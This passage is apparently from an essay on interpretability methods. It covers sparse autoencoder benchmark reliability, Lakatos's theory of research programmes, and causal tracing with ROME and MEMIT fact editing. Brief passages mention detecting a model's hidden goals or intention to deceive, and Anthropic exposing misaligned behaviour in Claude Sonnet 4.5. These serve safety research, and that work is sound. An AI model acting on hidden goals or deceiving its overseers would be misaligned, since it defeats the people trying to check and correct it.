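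When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, so the 9% reported in the paper's first version describes only some designs. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If a model represents something like an intention to deceive, that feature may well be rare, and an SAE could miss it with almost no effect on its reconstruction error. TopK's advantage over the other designs did not appear on a real language model, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

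### An audit of the standard tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six evaluations in SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to create. It tests whether each evaluation gives the same result when repeated, whether its score improves as a sparse autoencoder trains, and whether it agrees with the truth on artificial data.

Two of the evaluations, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the dictionary entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP switches off the entries most associated with one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for others.

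When 500 entries were switched off, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial data from the data's true features. At the standard SCR setting of ten entries, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained. TPP scores at the same setting barely correlated with how closely a dictionary matched the true features.

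Repeating a test on one unchanged SAE can also give quite different results. With 50 entries switched off, TPP averaged 0.094, but two single scores would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be trusted. The threshold for sparse probing with one entry was 0.035, and Korznikov and colleagues' trained and fixed dictionaries differed by about 0.03 on that test. Their scores were averages of three runs, so the threshold doesn't strictly apply, but a test this noisy could easily hide a modest advantage for the trained SAE.

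Noise can also produce apparent progress. Suppose a team tries ten versions of an SAE that are all equally good. On Chanin's figures for sparse probing with one entry, the best of the ten will score, on average, about 0.014 above their true level by luck. If the team publishes that version and others build on it, a series of honest papers can report improvements that never happened. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, a different variant won each round on many of the scores.

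Only 7 of the 34 scores he examined could reliably tell these variants apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error was also the steadiest score during training. This helps explain why researchers relied on it for so long, since it let them pick a clear winner, while the scores closer to practical use were often too noisy.

Chanin's best alternative was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Two single scores on it need to differ by only 0.004 to 0.008 to be told apart. In his artificial tests, SAEs that had found more accurate features generally scored higher on sparse probing, but the scores stopped distinguishing among the better SAEs. At one common setting, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, though their accuracy varied widely. He couldn't check automatic interpretability this way because artificial activations have no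 accompanying text to describe.

### What a tie with a random baseline implies

When a random baseline ties with a trained SAE, the tie shows that the score doesn't distinguish them, not that the SAE is useless. Suppose that 90% of good dictionaries would get a high score, and so would 90% of useless ones. A researcher who raised her estimate that SAEs work from 30% to 60% because of high scores should then return to 30%. She has no reason to go lower, because a good dictionary would have tied as well. A researcher who never relied on the scores has no reason to change her estimate.

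Both sets of critics accept this limit. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. The results on artificial data are stronger evidence against the SAE designs that failed, but features in that data occur independently of one another, unlike features in a real model.

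SAE researchers made similar points when an early version of the work on random networks appeared. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the person asking thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken, which is a weak reason for confidence in a method that free tools make so easy to adopt. Someone replied that those people might be mistaken, but not for the reasons in the paper. Anthropic had already trained a dictionary on a random one-layer network in 2023. Many of its entries responded to a single token, and Anthropic's researchers found no convincing interpretation for the rest. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

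The same commenter thought that single-token entries probably explain the high scores, since a language model can easily make predictions from a description such as "activates on this token". Heap and colleagues' finding about tokens fits this explanation well. Another commenter blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real ones.

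These are reasonable defences of SAEs, but they also weaken some of the earlier evidence for them. If automatic interpretability mostly rewards easy descriptions, then the high scores in earlier papers are poor evidence that their dictionaries had found anything important. Supporters have to rely on other evidence, such as the cases Google DeepMind lists in which SAEs helped researchers extract a model's hidden goal or notice that it was planning ahead.

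Researchers could also use random baselines in audits where investigators search for a model's hidden goal. They could give one group a fully trained SAE and another a restricted one, without telling either group which it had, and compare how often each finds the goal. This should be feasible, since Korznikov and colleagues needed only about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE.

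## Lakatos's test for a degenerating research programme

When random networks scored well on automatic interpretability, some researchers blamed the scoring method and kept their confidence in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had good reasons, but a researcher can answer almost any bad result by blaming something other than the idea she cares about. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) judged whether such answers were good science or excuses by what they led to over the following years.

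### Why one failed prediction settles so little

A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Newton's laws don't tell an astronomer what she will see tonight until she adds assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. If $H$ is the theory, $A$ the added assumptions and $O$ the observation they jointly imply, then

$$(H \wedge A) \rightarrow O, \quad \neg O \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \neg H \vee \neg A$$

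When a predicted observation fails to appear, the theory or one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but a scientist can't work out which by logic alone. She can always keep the theory by giving up an assumption.

In a 1970 paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos used an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path to show how a theory can survive failed predictions. An astronomer suggests that an unseen planet is pulling it off course. When nobody can find the unseen planet, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Newtonians would celebrate if any of these searches succeeded, but when they all fail, nobody concludes that Newton was wrong.

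The astronomer isn't being foolish, at least at first. Say he gives the theory odds of 4 to 1 and thinks each new assumption is as likely to be true as false. If the theory is true, the prediction fails only when the assumption is false, which is half the time. If the theory is false, assume for simplicity that the prediction always fails. Each failure then halves the odds on the theory:

$$4{:}1 \;\rightarrow\; 2{:}1 \;\rightarrow\; 1{:}1 \;\rightarrow\; 1{:}2 \;\rightarrow\; 1{:}4$$

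After one failure, the theory's probability has dropped only from 80% to 67%, while the assumption's has dropped from 50% to 17%, so he is right to replace the assumption. After four failures, the theory's probability is down to 20%, even though each replacement may have seemed sensible when he made it.

Lakatos would not have used these numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he argued that no logic lets facts confirm real scientific theories to a measurable degree, so he needed another way to tell a sensible replacement from an excuse.

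### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos's solution was to judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Researchers in a programme share a hard core of claims that they won't give up while they work in it. The other assumptions they need to make predictions form the protective belt, and when a prediction fails, they change something in the belt. A good programme includes hints about what to change, so a Newtonian who sees a planet stray from its predicted orbit knows to look for another body nearby.

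A programme makes theoretical progress when each new version predicts something that the previous version didn't and that neither rival programmes nor common sense would lead anyone to expect. It makes empirical progress when some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating unless it makes both kinds of progress.

One of Lakatos's main examples of progress is Edmond Halley's prediction of a comet's return. Halley used Newton's mechanics to work out the orbit from part of the comet's path, and decades later the comet returned when and where he had predicted. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia instead, they explained why, but in Lakatos's view their explanations never led to a successful new prediction.

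Lakatos later relaxed his definition of a new prediction. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the shift, but under the original definition this did not count as a new prediction because the fact was already known. Lakatos's co-author Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count if the programme's hard core was not designed to explain it, and Lakatos agreed. This matters for AI research, where people have often observed a model's behaviour long before anyone tries to explain it.

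### A programme that recovered

Prout's hypothesis is one of Lakatos's two extended illustrations in *Methodology of scientific research programmes*, which reprints the 1970 paper. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine was a problem because chemists measured its atomic weight at about 35.5. Prout's supporters kept the hypothesis and blamed impure samples. Chemists spent decades purifying their chlorine, but its measured weight stayed at about 35.5.

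In the early twentieth century, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, or isotopes, with weights close to 35 and 37. Chemists had failed to separate them because the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions. About 76% of chlorine atoms are the lighter kind, which gives

$$0.76 \times 35 + 0.24 \times 37 \approx 35.5$$

Prout's supporters had been right that the samples were impure, but they were wrong about the type of impurity. (Even a single isotope's weight is not an exact multiple of hydrogen's, so Prout was only approximately right.)

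Some supporters had given up long before this. Lakatos thought the programme had made progress even while the anomalies remained, because its supporters kept finding faults in the accepted methods of purification. A chemist in 1880 could easily have disagreed. Prout's hypothesis is famous partly because it recovered, so we can't infer from it how often programmes in this condition recover.

### Four questions to ask of a programme

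Lakatos's definitions translate into four questions that an outsider can ask:

1. Which claim do the programme's members refuse to give up?
2. What did they change after a prediction failed?
3. Did the change lead them to predict something new?
4. Did that prediction come true?

Interpretability has at least one case with good answers to all four. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then checked whether they could read the state of the board from its activations. A linear probe did poorly at identifying which squares held black or white pieces, but a nonlinear probe did well. This was evidence against the claim that networks represent concepts as directions.

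Nanda kept the claim but changed an assumption about which concept the network represented, suggesting that it might record whether a piece belonged to the player about to move instead of the piece's colour. If so, a linear probe should work with the new labels, and changing the activations along the probe's direction should change which moves the network treats as legal. Both predictions were correct.

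| | Prout's hypothesis | The Othello network | SAEs for detecting harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that members keep | Atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's | Networks represent concepts as directions | SAEs can find the directions a model uses for concepts |
| Change after the failure | Blame impure samples | "Mine or theirs" instead of "black or white" | Train further on chat transcripts |
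| New prediction | Pure samples will have whole-number weights | A linear probe will work with the new labels | The new dictionaries will match a linear probe |
| Result | Failed for chemically pure samples, roughly true for isotopes | Confirmed | Scores improved but stayed behind the probe |

A programme's hard core, the claim its members refuse to give up, is the part most open to dispute, because few programmes write it down. If the hard core of interpretability is that people can learn something about how networks work, no failed experiment will threaten it. If it is the narrower claim that an SAE's features are the units a model really computes with, Paulo and Belrose's finding that two training runs share only 30% of their features is already a serious problem for it. A defender can move between the two claims, perhaps without noticing, so it helps to ask which one she means before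 discussing results.

### Feyerabend's objection

Prout's supporters waited about a century for his programme to recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, asked what use the test is if recovery can take that long. Funders who drop every degenerating programme will end some that would have recovered, but if nobody has to act on the test's result, people may continue any programme they like. Feyerabend compared a test that nobody has to act on to a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest them.

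Lakatos's own circle provides an example of the first danger. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, compared two programmes that explained differences in average IQ between groups, one by environment and the other by heredity, and argued that the environmental programme was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported that people were scoring much higher than their parents or grandparents had. Heredity couldn't explain that rise, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

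Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists or funders what to do. He allowed people to keep working on a degenerating programme if they kept an honest record of its failed predictions or its lack of new ones. But in a 1971 paper he wrote that journals should reject such people's articles and that foundations should refuse them money, which exposes him to the first half of Feyerabend's objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in his surviving letters to Feyerabend and regards the problem as open.

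The honesty rule is more useful than Feyerabend acknowledged. It never forces anyone to abandon a programme, but it does forbid some behaviour, such as quietly replacing a score after doing badly on it. The DeepMind team followed the rule in 2025 by reporting that further training on chat transcripts had helped, but not enough. Funders with different amounts of patience can use a record like that to decide for themselves, without Lakatos setting a deadline. But the rule depends on people who may lose a job or a reference by following it.

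### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Lakatos's reply doesn't make clear why anyone should stay with a degenerating programme. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan gave a clearer account in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending time finding out what it can do. Laudan thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if its total is still lower.

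If an older method has solved 40 problems and solves 2 more each year, while a newer one has solved 5 and solves 4 more each year, the newer method won't catch up for seventeen and a half years. A company that needs a tool today should choose the older one, but a student choosing a thesis topic could reasonably choose the newer. The student is taking a risk, though, because a young method may be solving the easy problems first.

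A researcher can therefore say without contradiction that SAEs don't yet work well and that she intends to keep improving them. A field may also benefit if its members pursue different methods. The researcher still needs a reason to continue, and on Laudan's standard it has to be that SAEs are improving faster than the alternatives. This partly answers Feyerabend, since comparing rates of improvement provides some guidance without setting a time limit.

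People who defend interpretability often argue that it is worth pursuing. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong writer Charbel-Raphaël, criticises about 20 proposed ways that the field could make AI safer. A Google DeepMind researcher replied in the comments that interpretability was primarily a bet on giving researchers new abilities that they could later use to build alignment techniques. Another commenter said that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this argument proves too much. He has a point, because the argument supports any research whose benefits nobody can yet describe, and so gives no reason to choose interpretability over the alternatives.

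### The dispute over interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe the field's returns from more than a decade of work as "roughly nonexistent". They discuss five lines of research, including SAEs and saliency maps. In another case, researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. DeepMind researchers also spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled a particular task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

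Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue on theoretical grounds that any explanation of a modern model short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. This is a strong argument against expecting a complete account of a model that people can grasp. It is weaker against using interpretability to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model can tell a test from real use, because the answer can be short however large the model is.

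In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers sceptics in general. He argues that biologists haven't been discouraged by the difficulty of understanding living things, and he thinks neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and they are closed systems. He also lists cases in which research on a network's internals led to better networks. For instance, in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus invented a way to trace a classifier's answers back to its input and used it to find a design that was then the best at recognising images.

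Potts admits he has no comparable success to report for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving its training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. If Potts had to judge whether a model was safe to release, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for the long term.

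The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. On safety, which Hendrycks and Hiscott care about most, Potts nearly concedes their point. The successes he cites come from a much broader field, because he counts informal studies of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, even when they rely on intuition and trial and error. A field defined that broadly could hardly fail, since almost everyone who improves a model studies it first.

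Anthropic later exposed misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the model's activations. Whether this counts as a success for interpretability depends on how the field is defined. Google DeepMind treats it as one, and Potts could call it the safety example he lacked. But Hendrycks and Hiscott could also claim it, because Anthropic used a form of representation engineering, the approach they recommend, which works with patterns across many neurons and doesn't trace detailed mechanisms. They are also comparing the field with a rival that Hendrycks helped to develop.

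Neither article shows that interpretability is degenerating in Lakatos's sense. Hendrycks and Hiscott list disappointments with five methods, but they don't trace what researchers changed after each one or whether the changes led to new predictions. Low returns may justify spending less, as they recommend, but for decades Prout's hypothesis also produced little. Potts's list doesn't establish progress either, except where someone used an analysis to predict that a change would help and then tried it, as Zeiler and Fergus seem to have done.

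Charbel-Raphaël comes closer to Lakatos's charge against Marxists. He writes that interpretability researchers mostly explain phenomena already discovered by other means. His example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. Researchers observed grokking before they looked inside the network. He asks for counterexamples, and the Othello network is a reasonable one, though it is far smaller and simpler than a modern language model. Under Zahar's amendment, even grokking could count in the programme's favour if the explanation came from ideas that were not developed to account for it.

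The charge is more convincing against SAEs alone. Researchers revised them many times but mostly judged the revisions by scores that apply only to SAEs, and the prediction that SAE-based classifiers would hold up better on unfamiliar data failed. Potts, though enthusiastic about the wider field, satirises the method's supporters in his verse *Methodological disaster zone*, where they "scale back the claim, change the name". Scaling back a claim after bad results is honest, but it leaves a theory that predicts less than the one before, which is the opposite of theoretical progress.

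*Mech Interp Is Not Pre-Paradigmatic* (2025) responds to the same troubles by questioning the assumptions behind them. It describes a crisis in the kind of interpretability that began around 2022 and proposes parameter decomposition, which breaks a model's weights, instead of its activations, into simpler parts. The article argues that this resolves the known anomalies in theory. Lakatos would give a new approach no credit for fitting anomalies it was designed to fit. Its supporters would need to predict something new and be right.

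### Whether a method can degenerate

Lakatos designed his test for theories, and a method isn't true or false. The entries in an SAE come without any claim about what they mean. One solution is to test the claims people make for the method. A team can write down, before running the comparison, a prediction that its classifier will make fewer mistakes than a linear probe on requests from new sources. The DeepMind researcher who replied to Charbel-Raphaël liked practical tasks for the related reason that people who don't understand what is going on inside the model will fail at them.

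Lakatos had a second test, for work that predicts nothing about the world. He developed it while criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. That project raised smaller problems, whose solutions raised others. Carnap and his followers solved many of them, so the programme looked busy and successful, but in Lakatos's view they ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He called this a degenerating problem-shift. In the extreme case, people solve only problems that they created while trying to solve the original one.

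This test suits SAEs better than the one based on predictions. Early SAEs kept most entries at zero by penalising large values, which also made the remaining values too small. Researchers designed the gated SAE largely to correct this. It was good engineering, but it solved a problem that only people using SAEs had. Removing misleading patterns from a dataset is different, because people who have never heard of SAEs also need to do it. To apply the test, a reader could list the problems a method has solved in the past two years and cross out those that exist only because of the method. If little remains, the method has probably degenerated, even if its supporters have published many papers.

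Lakatos allowed a programme to end up solving a different problem from its original one, provided the new problem was at least as interesting. Supporters of SAEs can fairly say that finding a model's hidden goal meets this condition. Cleaning a dataset is useful, but a modest result for a method that some people hoped would explain everything a model does.

A method can also work when its inventors are wrong about why. Researchers might successfully edit a fact in a model while being mistaken about where the model stores it. A team deciding whether to continue should therefore test the explanation and the results separately, because evidence against one may not count against the other.

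## Causal tracing and the test it failed

Model editing worked, but later evidence cast doubt on its inventors' explanation of why. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) described causal tracing, a technique for finding where a language model stores a fact, and a second technique for changing the fact there. The funder Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work through an AI alignment grant. A year later, other researchers found that where tracing located a fact had almost nothing to do with how well an edit there worked.

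### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing measures how much each of a model's internal states contributes to a correct answer. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". A researcher runs the model three times:

1. She runs the prompt normally and saves the activations at every token and layer.
2. She runs it again, but adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Space Needle". The model loses some of the information about its subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
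3. She repeats the noisy run, but at one token and one layer she puts back the activations she saved from the first run. The rest of the model then computes as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored state carried information that the model needed for the answer. Meng and colleagues call the size of the recovery the indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

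Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the states that matter for this fact.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. Noise reduced this to 8.5%. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost. This large effect at the end of the subject's name was the new finding. States just before the answer also had large effects, which was unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

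Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. At the end of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect. This kind of trace can therefore locate a region of the model but hardly a single layer. Some facts also departed from the average pattern, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

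Based on the averages, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### How ROME and MEMIT write in a new fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They applied it at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, counting from 0, because the average effect of the MLPs was centred there.

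ROME treats one MLP weight matrix, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The key is a pattern of activations that stands for the subject, and the value is what the MLP adds to the activations in response. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers need a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads to "Paris". They get the key by averaging the activations inside the MLP at the end of "Space Needle" over several short contexts. They find the value by adjusting a list of numbers until the model outputs "Paris" when that list replaces the MLP's output. A penalty discourages values that also change how the model classifies the Space Needle.

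The researchers then change the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which they estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the store now returns the new value for the Space Needle. The formula also disturbs the other stored values as little as possible. For example, let $C$ and $W$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose the key $(1,0)$ should now return $(0,1)$. Then $\Lambda = (-1,1)$ and

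$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, while the perpendicular key $(0,1)$ returns the same value as before. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled for inserting into models. After nearly every edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. Fine-tuning one layer with a limit on how far each weight could move achieved this for only 48.7% of them. An edit should also leave similar subjects unchanged, and the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than the inserted one for 75.4% of prompts about such subjects, compared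 with 78.1% before editing.

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and selected layers 3 to 8, the whole range where MLPs seemed to matter. MEMIT calculates the total change needed by layer 8 and spreads it over the range. The first layer supplies a sixth of it, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the facts, compared with 50.2% when the same edits were made one after another with ROME.

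Meng and colleagues had also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Because this matched the average trace, they concluded that they accurately understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Average tracing effects and average edit success can peak in the same layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared traces and edits one fact at a time.

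They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. MEMIT's range is layers 4 to 9 in their numbering, which starts at 1. Many facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, including the first and the last, and scored each edit by

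$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the new answer's probability as far as possible. They also expressed the tracing effect as a fraction, the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five neighbouring layers. In one of their examples, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% normally and 0.1% with noise. If restoring five layers had raised the probability to 50%, the tracing effect would have been 49.9/92.2, or about 0.54.

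If tracing showed where to edit, facts with large tracing effects at a layer should be easier to edit at that layer. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so facts with larger effects were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could explain using the edited layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both.

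| Information used | Variation in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew the layer, the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from much worse results at the last layer. The 94.7% therefore doesn't mean that editors must choose their layer carefully. A defender of tracing could fairly object that the test was too easy, because nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, which left very little variation for tracing to explain.

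But tracing did little better on a harder measure, the score for rephrased prompts. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in that score, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. When Hase and colleagues averaged their three measures of success, larger tracing effects went with somewhat worse edits at most layers. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a technique that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should have worked best.

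### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Inserting a false answer may have been the wrong task, since knowing where a model stores "Seattle" might be more useful for erasing "Seattle" than for adding "Paris". Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other editing tasks and tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is "Spain".

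| Task | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

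Fact forcing closely resembles tracing, since both involve recovering the true answer from a noisy subject, though hardly anyone would want to make such an edit in practice. Even here, tracing added at most 3.2 points, and the edited layer remained a far better predictor. Fact amplification has the same goal without the noise, and tracing added less there, so Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the noisy input.

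Their tentative explanation for these small numbers is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 2 units in favour of "Seattle". Adding 10 units in favour of "Paris" would outweigh "Seattle", and subtracting 7 units would cancel it, whichever layer is edited. A trace could correctly show that the second layer contributes most, but an edit could succeed without that information. This example is too simple, because real layers also respond to what earlier layers have added.

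Hase and colleagues summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles the original ROME paper's conjecture about middle layers but covers a much wider range of layers. They find the idea surprising because rearranging a model's layers can badly damage it. They support this with a 2021 study of the language model BERT, but Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as showing that layers can be swapped with little effect. Neither group tested the idea directly.

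### What the comparison refuted

The failed claim was that a fact's trace shows which MLP layer to edit to change that fact. ROME still worked as an editing method, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

They also did not show that traces are wrong about recall. They think tracing helped reveal the role of MLPs at the end of the subject's name, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it answers, not where someone should intervene to change the answer. They limit their conclusions to short English prompts, the editing and tracing methods they tried, and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

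The choice of layers for ROME and MEMIT is harder to judge, because it relied on average traces, whereas Hase and colleagues tested individual ones. Early and middle layers were good places to edit, but a researcher could have found them without tracing, by trying edits at several layers.

How much the result matters depends on what a team wanted from ROME. Its inventors presented it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and said they didn't intend it for large-scale practical use. The result is serious for that kind of research because successful edits were part of their evidence about storage. Someone who only wants to update a model's facts still has a method that works, but has one less reason for choosing certain layers. In Lakatos's terms, tracing belongs to the protective belt of the practical programme but is much closer to the hard core of the explanatory one.

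Later studies have mostly supported the result. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work on more models in which the edited layer again predicted success better than tracing did. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that rewording a prompt can change the trace. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the trace pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence. The examples cover only two landmarks, but such shifts would be a problem for anyone using a trace to choose a single layer.

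Two studies look like exceptions. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits worked better at layers with larger average tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Both studies seem to compare layers with one another, as the original ROME study did, so their results can be correct even if the trace for an individual fact is no guide to editing that fact.

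Some researchers still start from causal tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) follows the original convention in choosing layers 3 to 10 of a Gemma 2 model, but it also compares eight possible layer ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. That comparison would be enough to choose the layers.

### Successful edits at random locations

Hase and colleagues had also questioned the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers.

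Wang and Veitch began with an existing method that fits a linear probe to each head's activations, selects the 16 heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed direction to their output while the model writes. They compared this with the same kind of edit at 16 randomly chosen heads, and repeated the random choice 16 times. Editing the selected heads produced clearly more truthful and informative answers, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Many researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the model represents truthfulness in those heads.

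Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers to favour the true ones, but allowed it to act only through the heads being tested. This worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning across all the heads, and it often worked just as well at the random heads.

Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers repeated the experiment with single heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 allowed an edit as good as full fine-tuning, and none of the 5 had scored highly with the probe. If the same proportion held throughout the model, more than 200 heads would work. Someone who found one of them might think it was where the model represents truthfulness, even though many others would work equally well.

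This is one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness is much broader than a single fact like the location of the Space Needle, which a model might store in fewer places. But similar caution applies to facts, because ROME scored highly at every tested layer except the last. When an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at one of them is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

The first comparison with random heads was misleading because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate what to add to them. A head that did badly with the probe therefore probably also got a poor edit. To use editing as evidence of location, a researcher would need to find the best edit she can at the random locations too. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank answers it is given. Wang and Veitch think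 these heads may have some connection with what the model knows, but they don't consider the advantage rigorous evidence even of that.

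## Why model editing research went on after 2023

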